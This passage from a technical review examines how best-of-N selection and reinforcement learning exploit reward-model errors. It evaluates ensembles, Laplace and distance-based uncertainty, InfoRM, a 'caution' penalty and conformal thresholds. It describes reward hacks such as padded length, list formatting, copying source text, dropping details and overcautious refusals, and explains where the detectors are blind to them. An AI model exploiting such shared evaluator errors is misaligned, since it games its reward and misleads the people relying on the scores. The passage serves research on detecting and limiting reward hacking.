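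Adjusting N for each prompt can add less than choosing a good fixed limit. Suppose the evaluator behaves as in the worked example on half of the prompts and ranks perfectly on the other half, with $Q(u) = u$ for every $u$. Always using N = 64 gives an average true reward of 0.61. The best fixed limit, N = 8, gives 0.76. A perfect controller that used N = 5 on the first half and N = 64 on the second would reach 0.82. Most of the available improvement therefore comes from the fixed limit, which needs no runtime signal. A per-prompt controller that scored 0.70 would look like a success if compared only with N = 64, but it would be worse than always using N = 8.

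## Ensemble disagreement and other estimates of the evaluator's own uncertainty

To do better than a fixed limit on N, a controller needs a reliability signal that it can compute without labels. One natural choice is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of evaluators trained on the same preference data. Developers measure how far apart the evaluators' scores are on each new output.

### Why evaluators with the same training data disagree

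Suppose that in every training pair, the better answer is both more accurate and longer, by the same amount. An evaluator that scores only accuracy fits this data perfectly, as does one that scores only length or any mixture of the two. Randomness in training therefore determines how much weight each evaluator gives to each feature. If a search then finds an answer that is long and wrong, its scores will differ across the ensemble.

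Reward models that are about equally accurate on held-out data can still disagree about which outputs are best, a problem machine-learning researchers call *underspecification*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data that resembled the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy at the middle size averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several candidates may be about equally good. But the outputs that one reward model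 scored highest also got clearly lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds, and larger models had the same problem.

Disagreement is informative only if the randomness in training makes the members differ. If every training run in the example produced a model that weighted accuracy and length equally, all the members would overrate the long, wrong answer by the same amount and the disagreement would be zero.

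### Ways to get a spread of scores

Training each ensemble member separately takes the most compute. Sharing a single frozen language model, the *backbone*, takes less. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and each member is only a small network, or *head*, that scores the embedding. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies in between. It keeps the backbone's weights fixed but adds small trainable matrices to its layers for each member, so that members can process the text differently.

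Dropout gives an uncertainty estimate from one trained model. It switches off a random subset of the network's units, normally only during training. If a system leaves it on and scores the same output 20 times, the spread of the scores serves as the estimate. Some researchers also use this method inside tree search.

A *Laplace approximation* doesn't need repeated scoring. Many settings of a model's weights fit the training data almost as well as the best one does, and the method approximates this range with a normal distribution around the best setting. The distribution is narrow in directions where a change would soon spoil the fit, and wide where it would hardly matter. For a linear head, which multiplies an embedding $z$ by a list of weights, the uncertainty of the score is

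$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \kappa I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

$z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in training pair $i$. The factor $w_i$ is largest when the model scores the two almost equally, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly training pulls the head's weights toward zero. For example, the embeddings might have two features, and the responses in each of 100 training pairs might differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. If $\kappa$ and every $w_i$ are 1, $H$ is diagonal with entries 101 and 1. The uncertainty is then about 0.1 for a response with embedding (1, 0) and 1 for a response with embedding (0, 1).

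Comparing members' scores directly can be misleading because training on pairs depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of a member's scores for one prompt doesn't affect the training loss, so two members could rank the candidates identically but differ by 5 on every one, which would look like strong disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small training penalty on the square of $r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)$, which keeps each pair's scores centered near zero. At runtime, a system can also subtract each member's average score over the prompt's candidates from that member's scores.

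### From several scores to one choice

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ that $K$ members give an output:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_k r_k \qquad \text{variance-penalized: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2$$

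The last two are forms of *pessimism*, or selection by a cautious estimate of quality. With four members and three candidates, all three rules can choose different outputs:

| Candidate | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 4, 2 | **5.00** | 2 | 0.50 |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.25 | **3** | 3.16 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.25 | 2 | **3.41** |

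A has the best mean only because one member scores it far higher than the others do. The worst-case rule picks B, a mediocre answer that no member scores low. The penalized score picks A when λ is below about 0.10, C when it is between about 0.10 and 0.67, and B when it is higher. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so developers would have to halve λ to keep the same choices.

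All three rules adjust individual candidates without changing N. A per-prompt controller could instead average the disagreement over the candidates and lower N when the average is high, but the early selection experiments didn't try this.

### The early selection experiments

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the model that wrote the responses had 1.4 billion. Most ensembles had five members of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data but with different random seeds for the initial scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They tested best-of-N on 1,000 prompts with N up to 12,500.

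The ensembles ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold reward scale, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence. The gold reward never turned downward with worst-case or variance-penalized selection, and it did so with plain averaging only when the labels were noisy. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference. But the setup favored ensembles because the labels were flipped at random, so they contained no consistent bias for all five members to learn.

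Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and got a more modest result. They selected Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, then used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat an ordinary output from the base model. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for a five-member ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 90% when the members also came from different pretraining runs. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language-model judge also preferred the ensemble with different pretraining seeds on Reddit summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on assistant replies.

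Those win rates are for the mean of the five scores. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest score rarely made much difference, and the mean was usually the best option or close to it. Averaging several noisy scores gives a more accurate score, so most of the benefit here came from better evaluation and very little from detecting unreliable scores. The noisy-label runs of Coste and colleagues are stronger evidence that disagreement can reveal an unreliable evaluator, because penalizing disagreement prevented a decline that averaging alone did not.

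Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested the Laplace approximation in a similar setup, with a 70-million-parameter proxy. They applied it to the LoRA weights, so the gradient of the score with respect to those weights replaces the embedding in the formula. Penalizing uncertain candidates reduced the decline in gold reward at large N. An ordinary ensemble also clearly beat a single model, and adding a Laplace estimate to each member improved it further.

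Their combined penalty uses the variance of an average of independent scores, $\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \Lambda_k$, where $\Lambda_k$ is the Laplace variance of member $k$. This variance doesn't depend on how much the members' scores differ. If two members score an answer 0 and 10, the penalty is the same as if both had scored it 5 with the same Laplace variances. A formula that also included the disagreement might do better.

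### Hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models against the ensembles with reinforcement learning and looked at how the outputs changed. They identified five hacks that survived because the members shared the error:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About half of them had a list format after training, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data, whether preferred or rejected.
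- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries copied more from the original post, and a measure of overlap with the post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter when the reward was for factual consistency.
- Those news summaries also dropped specific details such as numbers, presumably because a vague summary is harder to contradict.

Reinforcement learning pushes outputs much further than best-of-64 does, so the list doesn't show how often selection alone would run into the same errors. But features such as length vary even among ordinary samples, so a search can exploit them.

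Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, all the members may extrapolate the effect of length in the same wrong direction. The researchers suspect that dropout has the same weakness, and recommend signals that explicitly measure distance from the training data.

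Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a version of this. Write the score that member $k$ gives to output $y$ as

$$r_k(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + e_k(y)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the average error over all possible training runs, and $e_k$ is the member's own deviation from that average. Averaging over $K$ members shrinks the last term in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ and leaves $b$ untouched. The theorem extends this to the results of optimization. If a system reweights its outputs by the exponential of the ensemble's mean score, its true reward converges at the same rate to what it would get by optimizing $r^* + b$. When $b$ is zero, a large enough ensemble does as well as the true reward would. When it isn't, extra members only make the ensemble more consistently wrong.

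Disagreement can't reveal the shared error either, because $b$ cancels when you subtract one member's score from another's. Suppose a concise answer has a true reward of 5 and a padded one has 3, but every member adds 4 points to the padded answer for its length. The mean scores are then about 5 and 7. If the members' individual errors have the same spread for both answers, the variance penalty is also the same, and the padded answer wins regardless of the ensemble's size.

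The theorem assumes bounded scores and ensemble members drawn independently from the same training process. Its guarantee also weakens quickly as the temperature $T$ falls and selection becomes stronger, because the bound contains a factor that can be as large as $e^{2B/T}/T$, where $B$ is the largest possible score. For $B = 5$, that is about 1.5 at $T = 5$ and 22,000 at $T = 1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, so it is still unknown how many members a real system would need.

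### Disagreement can rise close to the training data

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement rose as outputs got closer to the training data, the opposite of what we would expect if it mostly reflected unfamiliarity. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on preference pairs, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models.

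As the penalty increased, the average disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, while the outputs' distance from the average training example, measured inside one of the reward models, fell from 0.175 to 0.163. A controller would therefore have rated the model with the strongest penalty the most reliable if it used distance, but the least reliable if it used disagreement.

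This evidence is thin because it comes from three settings, three ensemble members and one family of models. The researchers apparently measured distance before the further training and disagreement during it, so the two measurements may be of different outputs. The evidence is even weaker for the paper's larger claim, that conservative training makes later reward hacking worse. The paper measures hacking as the normalized proxy reward minus the normalized true reward, which was negative most of the time. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect partly to a loss of randomness in the outputs, but randomness barely differed between the three versions. In places they also say that the outputs moved away from the training data, which their own measurements contradict.

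The basic observation is still plausible. An output can be close to the average training example even when few training pairs are similar to it, or when the similar pairs have conflicting labels. In those cases, the data does little to determine its score.

### How well the estimates predict error

A controller mainly needs low uncertainty to go with low error. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* on three datasets of rated responses. Each method predicted the ratings and estimated its own uncertainty. The researchers measured the error on the half of the test set where that uncertainty was lowest, and on random halves for comparison. A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks, and a packed ensemble fits several smaller networks into a single one. Each cell in the table gives the mean squared error, followed by R²,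 the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Estimator | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random half) | 0.611 / 0.357 | 1.481 / 0.563 | 0.173 / 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.437 / 0.369 | 0.949 / 0.607 | 0.073 / 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 / 0.395 | 0.473 / 0.632 | 0.110 / 0.881 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.476 / 0.462 | 0.491 / 0.710 | 0.103 / 0.905 |

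Every estimator reduces the error, by between 22% and 68%, but the improvements in R² are less impressive. On HelpSteer, dropout cut the error by 28% but barely changed R². That can only happen if the ratings in the trusted half vary less to begin with, so dropout mostly picked out responses with similar ratings, for which any sensible guess is close. R² is the more relevant measure because best-of-N has to tell good responses from bad ones, and the packed ensemble improves R² the most of the three estimators.

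A method can also look good in this test because its predictions are better, even if its uncertainty estimates are poor. Pan and colleagues got the best results on all three datasets with their own method, which predicts a range of possible ratings and calibrates that range on held-out data.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four designs for estimating a reward model's uncertainty: 20 heads on a shared backbone, an ensemble of eight LoRA members, 20 rounds of dropout, and a Laplace approximation for a linear head. It tests them on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, using backbones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The LoRA and dropout versions stop at 4 billion because they needed so much computation. The Laplace head did best in most settings, but the 20 heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice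 of design. Designs that kept the backbone frozen did much better when its developers had already tuned it as a reward model.

The ranking in *RewardUQ* depends on a score that mixes accuracy with confidence:

$$S = \frac{c_{\text{right}}}{a + 0.2\,(1-a)} - \frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{(1-a) + 0.2\,a}$$

Here $a$ is the evaluator's accuracy, and $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of all pairs that it judges confidently and gets right or wrong, respectively. A judgment is confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. An evaluator that is always confident gets 0.24 at 70% accuracy and 0.62 at 90% accuracy, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right judgments from its wrong ones in either case. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator's uncertainty is a useful warning of error.

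Pan and colleagues drew their test data from the training distribution, and RewardBench consists of ready-made pairs, so neither comparison tested the estimates on outputs that a search had selected for their high scores. A runtime controller has to work on such outputs, and an evaluator's errors are concentrated among them. An estimator that does well in these tests could therefore still fail when used in a controller.

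### Costs and blind spots

An ensemble of full models is expensive to run. The ten 2-billion-parameter reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) take up about 9.34 GB each, or over 90 GB together. Five members and 64 candidates mean 320 evaluations per prompt instead of 64. Running the members in parallel shortens the wait, but the amount of computation stays the same. The alternatives are cheaper in different ways:

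| Estimator | Extra memory | Extra work per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | A full model per extra member | A full pass per extra member |
| LoRA members | Small matrices per member | A full pass per extra member |
| Several heads | A small network per member | Very little |
| Dropout before the last layer | None | Repeats of the last layer |
| Laplace, linear head | One matrix | One matrix calculation |
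| Laplace, LoRA weights | Covariance of the LoRA weights | A gradient calculation |

The ensembles that need the least compute also share the most parameters between members. If a shared backbone gives nearly the same embedding to a correct program and a subtly broken one, every head will score the two almost equally and disagreement will stay low. A Laplace approximation for a linear head has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which LoRA ensembles improved best-of-N about as much as ensembles of full models did, while ensembles that shared everything except the last layer brought little improvement.

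Dropout and Laplace estimates both start from one trained model, so they can easily miss that another training run would have produced a quite different model. Comparing models from separate fine-tuning runs can reveal this, but those models share any errors that came from their common pretraining. Pretraining each model separately removes part of this problem, but few developers would pay for that to build an evaluator. Using reward models from different companies is more practical, though they may have learned from the same public preference data.

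No estimator in the table can detect a consistent error in the labels. In the Laplace formula, for example, $H$ depends on how the two responses in each pair differ and on how far apart their scores are, but not on which response people preferred. If someone reversed every label in the training set and retrained the linear head, its scores would change sign, so the evaluator would favor the responses people had rejected, but its uncertainty would stay exactly the same.

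## Detecting unfamiliar outputs by distance and density

All the members of an ensemble can overrate an output that is unlike anything in their training data, and comparing their scores then won't reveal the error. A more direct check is to measure how closely each output resembles a *reference set* of known outputs, such as the evaluator's training examples or ordinary samples from the base model. The system usually compares features inside a model rather than the text itself. This check is useful only to the extent that the evaluator makes its mistakes on unfamiliar outputs.

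### Ways to measure unfamiliarity

Suppose a model represents each answer with two features, its length and its number of reasoning steps. Both are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, where longer answers usually have more steps (a correlation of 0.9). Answer A is 2 standard deviations above average on both features. Answer B is just as long, but its number of steps is 2 standard deviations below average. Both have the same ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average, 2.8, even though B is much more unusual because long answers rarely have so few steps.

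The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the reference set, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For the two answers,

$$D(A)^2 = \frac{4 + 4 - 7.2}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 4.2 \qquad D(B)^2 = \frac{4 + 4 + 7.2}{1 - 0.9^2} = 80$$

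so the distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. If the reference outputs follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. About 12% of reference outputs then lie farther out than A, and practically none lie farther out than B. Ranking outputs by this distance is also the same as ranking them by their density under the normal distribution.

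In 2022, researchers used a variant of this method with language models to flag harmful requests, with only harmless requests as the reference set. They subtracted the squared distance that ignores correlations, which is 8 for both A and B, so the results would be −3.8 and 72. With features from a 52-billion-parameter model, the AUC for telling harmful requests from helpful ones was about 0.85, and it rose to 0.94 after the detector had seen ten harmful examples. With ten examples, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached with none.

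The Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as a single cloud. If the set contains math solutions and chat replies in two separate clusters, its average lies in the gap between them, and an unfamiliar output at that average gets a distance of zero. *Nearest-neighbor distance* avoids this by measuring the distance from an output to the closest reference output, or to the closest few. However, it needs the whole reference set at runtime, and one odd reference output can make similar odd outputs look familiar.

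A third option is *prediction error*. A network learns to reproduce the numbers that a second, fixed network computes for the reference outputs, and the learning network's error on a new output measures how unfamiliar that output is. For example, if outputs have two features, $a$ and $b$, the fixed network might compute $2a + 3b$. The learning network starts with $a - b$, and $b$ is 0 in every reference output. Training corrects the coefficient of $a$ but doesn't change the coefficient of $b$, which never affects the error, so the network ends up computing $2a - b$. Its squared error is 0 when $b = 0$, but 16 when $b = 1$ and 64 when $b = 2$.

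### InfoRM

An ordinary reward model's features describe much besides quality, such as topic and tone, so an output can be far from the reference set for harmless reasons. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM that discards most of this. It has to compute its score from a short list of 128 or 256 numbers, known as an *information bottleneck*. For each number, the model produces a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ and then draws a random value from that normal distribution. Besides the usual loss for predicting preferences, training adds a charge for each number:

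$$\beta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

A number with $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ is pure noise and adds nothing to the loss. With $m = 2$ and $s = 0.5$, it carries information and adds about 0.23 to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. Training therefore keeps information about a response only if it improves the preference predictions enough to offset this penalty. Even with the penalty, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than a standard reward model on RewardBench, and about equally accurate on held-out pairs from its own training distribution.

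Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four open base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on conversations and used the fine-tuned models to generate reference outputs. They then trained these models further with reinforcement learning and measured how far the new responses were from the reference outputs in InfoRM's feature space.

GPT-4 checked the responses for three signs of hacking: severe repetition, overcautious refusal of a harmless request, and straying far from the question. In one example, the response answered a question about soil for cacti, wished the reader good luck, and then gave advice about moving succulents outdoors and pruning them.

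Across 15 datasets and all four models, the hacked responses lay much farther from the reference set than the others, which mostly overlapped with it. Miao and colleagues show this only in plots and don't give an AUC or an error rate, so readers can't tell how many hacked responses a given threshold would miss or how many good ones it would flag.

They also use the distance as a training alarm by counting the share of responses beyond the chi-squared threshold that about 1% of reference outputs should exceed. With 128 features, an average output has a squared distance of 128, and the threshold is about 168. The share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping at that point gave a better model than training to the end against a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty.

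An earlier paper from the same group, *InfoRM* (2024), used nearest-neighbor distance for this. It grouped the trained model's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's center to the closest reference output, and added up the distances weighted by cluster size. If 90 responses form a cluster at distance 0.5 and 10 form one at distance 8, the total is 125, compared with 50 if all 100 were at distance 0.5. This total covers a whole batch of responses, so it can't be used to pick out a single bad candidate at runtime.

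The newer method does give a distance for each response, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. GPT-4 labeled responses by whether they looked degenerate, without checking whether the evaluator had overrated them, so a fluent, relevant but wrong answer would count as normal. Repetitive or off-topic text is unusual almost by definition, so the plots show only that distance detects the easiest kind of hack.

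Before testing the features, Miao and colleagues also apply an extra mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more, and they remove outlying reference outputs so that the rest look more like a normal distribution. Removing outliers makes the reference set look more compact than it is, so more than 1% of ordinary outputs will exceed the 1% threshold.

The method also depends heavily on the features and the distance measure. In a standard reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, so developers would have to run InfoRM alongside their existing evaluator to use the test. Even in InfoRM's features, Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate the hacked responses. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary outputs vary in each direction, did separate them, so the hacked responses must stand out mainly in directions where ordinary outputs barely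 vary.

### Which outputs belong in the reference set

Miao and colleagues also prove that, for a linear reward, subtracting the Mahalanobis distance amounts to using the lowest score consistent with the training data. The result closely resembles the Laplace approximation for a linear head, except that the distance is based on the spread of the fine-tuned model's outputs rather than the differences between responses in the evaluator's training pairs. They treat the two as interchangeable by assuming that both responses in each training pair are drawn independently from the fine-tuned model.

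In the experiments, the reward model learned from preference data published by Anthropic, and the fine-tuned models learned from a separate collection of chatbot conversations. The distance therefore measured how unusual a response was for the fine-tuned model, which may be quite different from how unusual it was for the reward model.

This matters even more for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning moves the whole distribution of responses, so a large distance at least means that the distribution has changed. In best-of-N, every candidate comes from the base model. If the reference set does too, about 1% of candidates will lie beyond a 1% threshold no matter how good the evaluator is. A batch of 64 will then contain at least one such candidate about half the time.

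### Caution

The most direct test of such a signal in best-of-N is a method that Yu and colleagues call *caution*. It adapts *random network distillation*, a technique from reinforcement learning that uses prediction error to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar situations. Caution uses the error as a penalty:

1. Freeze the reward model and read out the features that its first ten layers compute for a prompt and response.
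2. Have the base model answer problems from the GSM8K training set and collect up to 5,000 responses. Nobody has to label them.
3. Train a lightweight network to predict the reward model's features for these responses.
4. At runtime, use the squared difference between the predicted and actual features of each candidate as its penalty.
5. Put the scores and penalties on a common scale, combine them, and return the candidate with the best result.

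The reward model computes its own features anyway, so the extra work is one pass through the small network for each candidate.

Yu and colleagues write the combined score as the reward minus $\lambda$ times the penalty. However, they describe $\lambda = 1$ as using the penalty alone, so the experiments must have used a weighted average:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the standardized score and $\alpha$ is the standardized penalty. The best results on GSM8K came at $\lambda = 0.8$, where the penalty counts four times as much as the score.

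They tested the method on the three tasks described earlier, with the same models. The network that predicts features had seen only GSM8K problems, so the other two tasks also test whether the penalty carries over to new kinds of prompt. At N = 512 the accuracies were:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | **11.9%** | **22.1%** |
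| Score and penalty | **81.1%** | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Adding the penalty to the score helps on all three tasks, but a developer could also avoid the decline by choosing a smaller fixed N. Compared with the score alone at its best N, the score and penalty together at N = 512 do better on GSM8K and worse on the other two tasks. This comparison slightly favors the score alone, because finding its best N takes labeled examples from each task. Even so, the combined method cannot yet replace the audit.

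Yu and colleagues also compared caution with ordinary random network distillation, in which the fixed network has random weights. They varied $\lambda$ for both on GSM8K and measured accuracy at N = 512:

| Weight on the penalty ($\lambda$) | Reward-model features | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
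| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The reward model's features clearly work better than those from random weights, but this doesn't quite establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty has to use what the reward model has learned about the task. A network with random weights has learned nothing about text, so features from any pretrained language model might have worked just as well. Separating the two explanations would take a third run, with features from a pretrained model that was never trained to score responses.

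### Typical outputs and trustworthy scores

Does the penalty find the outputs that the evaluator gets wrong, or does it just favor typical outputs?

The results for the penalty alone are the strongest evidence for the second reading. If the penalty marked the evaluator's errors, the scores of the remaining candidates would be fairly reliable, and using them should improve the selection. But adding the scores to the penalty raises accuracy by only 0.8 points on GSM8K, lowers it by 1.8 points on MATH-500, and halves it on BIG-Bench Hard. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being misleading on problems much harder than its training data. That is probably right, but it also means the penalty left many overrated candidates in place. A larger weight on the penalty might have helped on BIG-Bench Hard, but only by moving the system closer to ignoring the evaluator.

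The training data supports the same conclusion. The small network learns from the base model's own samples and never sees labels or the reward model's training examples. Yu and colleagues say they use the samples as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, but the network directly learns what the base model usually writes for grade-school math problems.

Their theorem assumes that unfamiliarity and reward-model error are connected, so it doesn't settle whether they are. In its simplified setting, the reward model can be wrong only in unfamiliar directions, and the true reward depends only on familiar ones. Any effect an unfamiliar feature has on the score is therefore an error, so penalizing the feature is bound to help.

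The theorem also assumes that the small network learns from outputs that vary only in the familiar directions, while the candidates vary in all of them. In the experiments, the same model produced both the training outputs and the candidates. A network that learned the features perfectly would have almost no error on new candidates for similar problems, and the penalty would vanish. The results show a similar pattern. The networks that fit the features best, with an error of 0.127, led to 78.4% or 80.2% accuracy at N = 512, while simpler networks with about twice the error reached 81.3% to 82.2%. The signal therefore depends on the network fitting the features somewhat poorly, and a developer can't improve it by training the network as well as possible.

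The penalty probably responds partly to mere formatting. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer after four hash signs. In every example that Yu and colleagues print, the high-scoring wrong response omits this marker and the low-scoring right response includes it. One of these wrong responses is the long laundry solution, which the penalty moved from first place to 996th. Another divided a monthly interest rate as if it were annual and arrived at $105 instead of $106.

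Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters those out. A one-line check for the marker would also filter them out, without a neural network. They don't report how much of the improvement would remain after such a check.

Selecting typical outputs can still work well when a model gets most problems right, because its typical answer is then usually correct. Majority voting works for the same reason. The comparisons included soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson but not majority voting, the natural baseline for testing this explanation. The penalty's success on BIG-Bench Hard is harder to explain this way, because most of the model's answers there were wrong. Perhaps the penalty favored complete, tidy solutions that resemble those for grade-school math.

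The difference between typical and trustworthy outputs matters most to a controller when the evaluator's errors are common. Suppose 40% of the candidates for a prompt make the same mistake and the evaluator scores it highly. Those candidates are typical, so neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the prediction error will flag them. Caution also uses only features from the reward model's first ten layers, so errors that arise in a later layer, or in the final step that turns features into a score, can't affect its penalty.

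### Good outputs are unusual too

The opposite mistake is to penalize an output because it is unusually good. Search draws many candidates to find one that the base model rarely produces, such as a correct answer to a problem it solves 5% of the time.

Yu and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' method, which keeps the selected outputs close to the base model's distribution, is too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike, including better ones. The Caution method is meant to be more selective because it uses the reward model's features. But its penalty still rises with any unfamiliar feature, whether that feature makes the reward model overrate or underrate the output.

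How much this costs depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a penalty effectively rules out 80% of right answers, independently of one another, and that the evaluator would otherwise recognize any right answer:

| Base model's accuracy | Chance that 64 samples include a right answer | Chance that one survives the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 93% |
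| 5% | 96% | 47% |
| 1% | 47% | 12% |

The same penalty does no harm on easy problems but removes at least half of the benefit of search on the hardest ones. This difference would hardly show in an average over GSM8K, where the model already does well.

There is very little evidence about how often these methods reject good outputs, since neither Yu and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues report a rate. The reinforcement learning experiments by Miao and colleagues are mildly reassuring, because subtracting the distance from InfoRM's score during training evidently didn't ruin ordinary chat replies. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the Llama2-7B model trained with this penalty 28% of the time and the model trained without it 24% of the time, with ties on the rest. On the harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common, the figures were 39% and 16%. These figures compare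 typical replies, though, so they don't show whether the penalty would reject a rare solution to a hard problem.

For caution, accuracy with the penalty alone was 0.8 to 1.7 points lower at N = 512 than at its peak on all three tasks. The most typical output could be slightly worse than a moderately typical one, or the drop could be mostly a winner's curse in the measured peaks.

Developers who have run an audit can measure the rejection rate without new labels. They can compute the penalty for each candidate in the audit, take the prompts where the score alone would select a right answer, and count how often adding the penalty changes the choice to a wrong one. They should count separately for prompts that the base model usually gets right and prompts that it usually gets wrong, because a low overall rate could come entirely from the easy prompts.

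## Conformal thresholds and judges that abstain

Disagreement and distance both give a number for each output, but neither provides a cutoff. A developer who sees a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 still has to decide whether that is large enough to stop trusting the evaluator. *Conformal prediction* uses labeled examples to turn any such number into a threshold or an interval with a stated error rate.

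### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, needs a *calibration set* of labeled examples that played no part in training the evaluator. Suppose a developer has 19 prompts, one answer to each from the base model, and a careful rating of every answer from 0 to 10. The evaluator scores the same answers on the same scale. Subtracting the rating from the score gives the evaluator's overestimate, and in ascending order the 19 overestimates are:

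−2.1, −1.6, −1.3, −0.9, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 3.5

For an error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ examples, the developer takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest overestimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 18th smallest, which is 2.2. If the evaluator gives a new answer 7.5, the developer can say that the answer's true quality is at least 7.5 − 2.2 = 5.3.

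This works because the new answer's overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, as long as the answer comes from the same source as the other 19. It is no larger than 2.2 if it takes one of the lowest 18 places, which happens 90% of the time. Writing $\hat r$ for the score, $r^*$ for the true quality and $q$ for the chosen overestimate, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\left(r^* \ge \hat r - q\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

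The bound holds even if the evaluator is bad, but it is looser because the overestimates are larger. A small calibration set also limits how low $\alpha$ can go. With only 19 ranked overestimates, a 96% bound ($\alpha = 0.04$) would need a 20th, so there is no finite bound at that level.

The argument requires the calibration examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists common ways to break exchangeability, such as updating the model after calibration or letting an adversary choose queries after seeing the calibration set.

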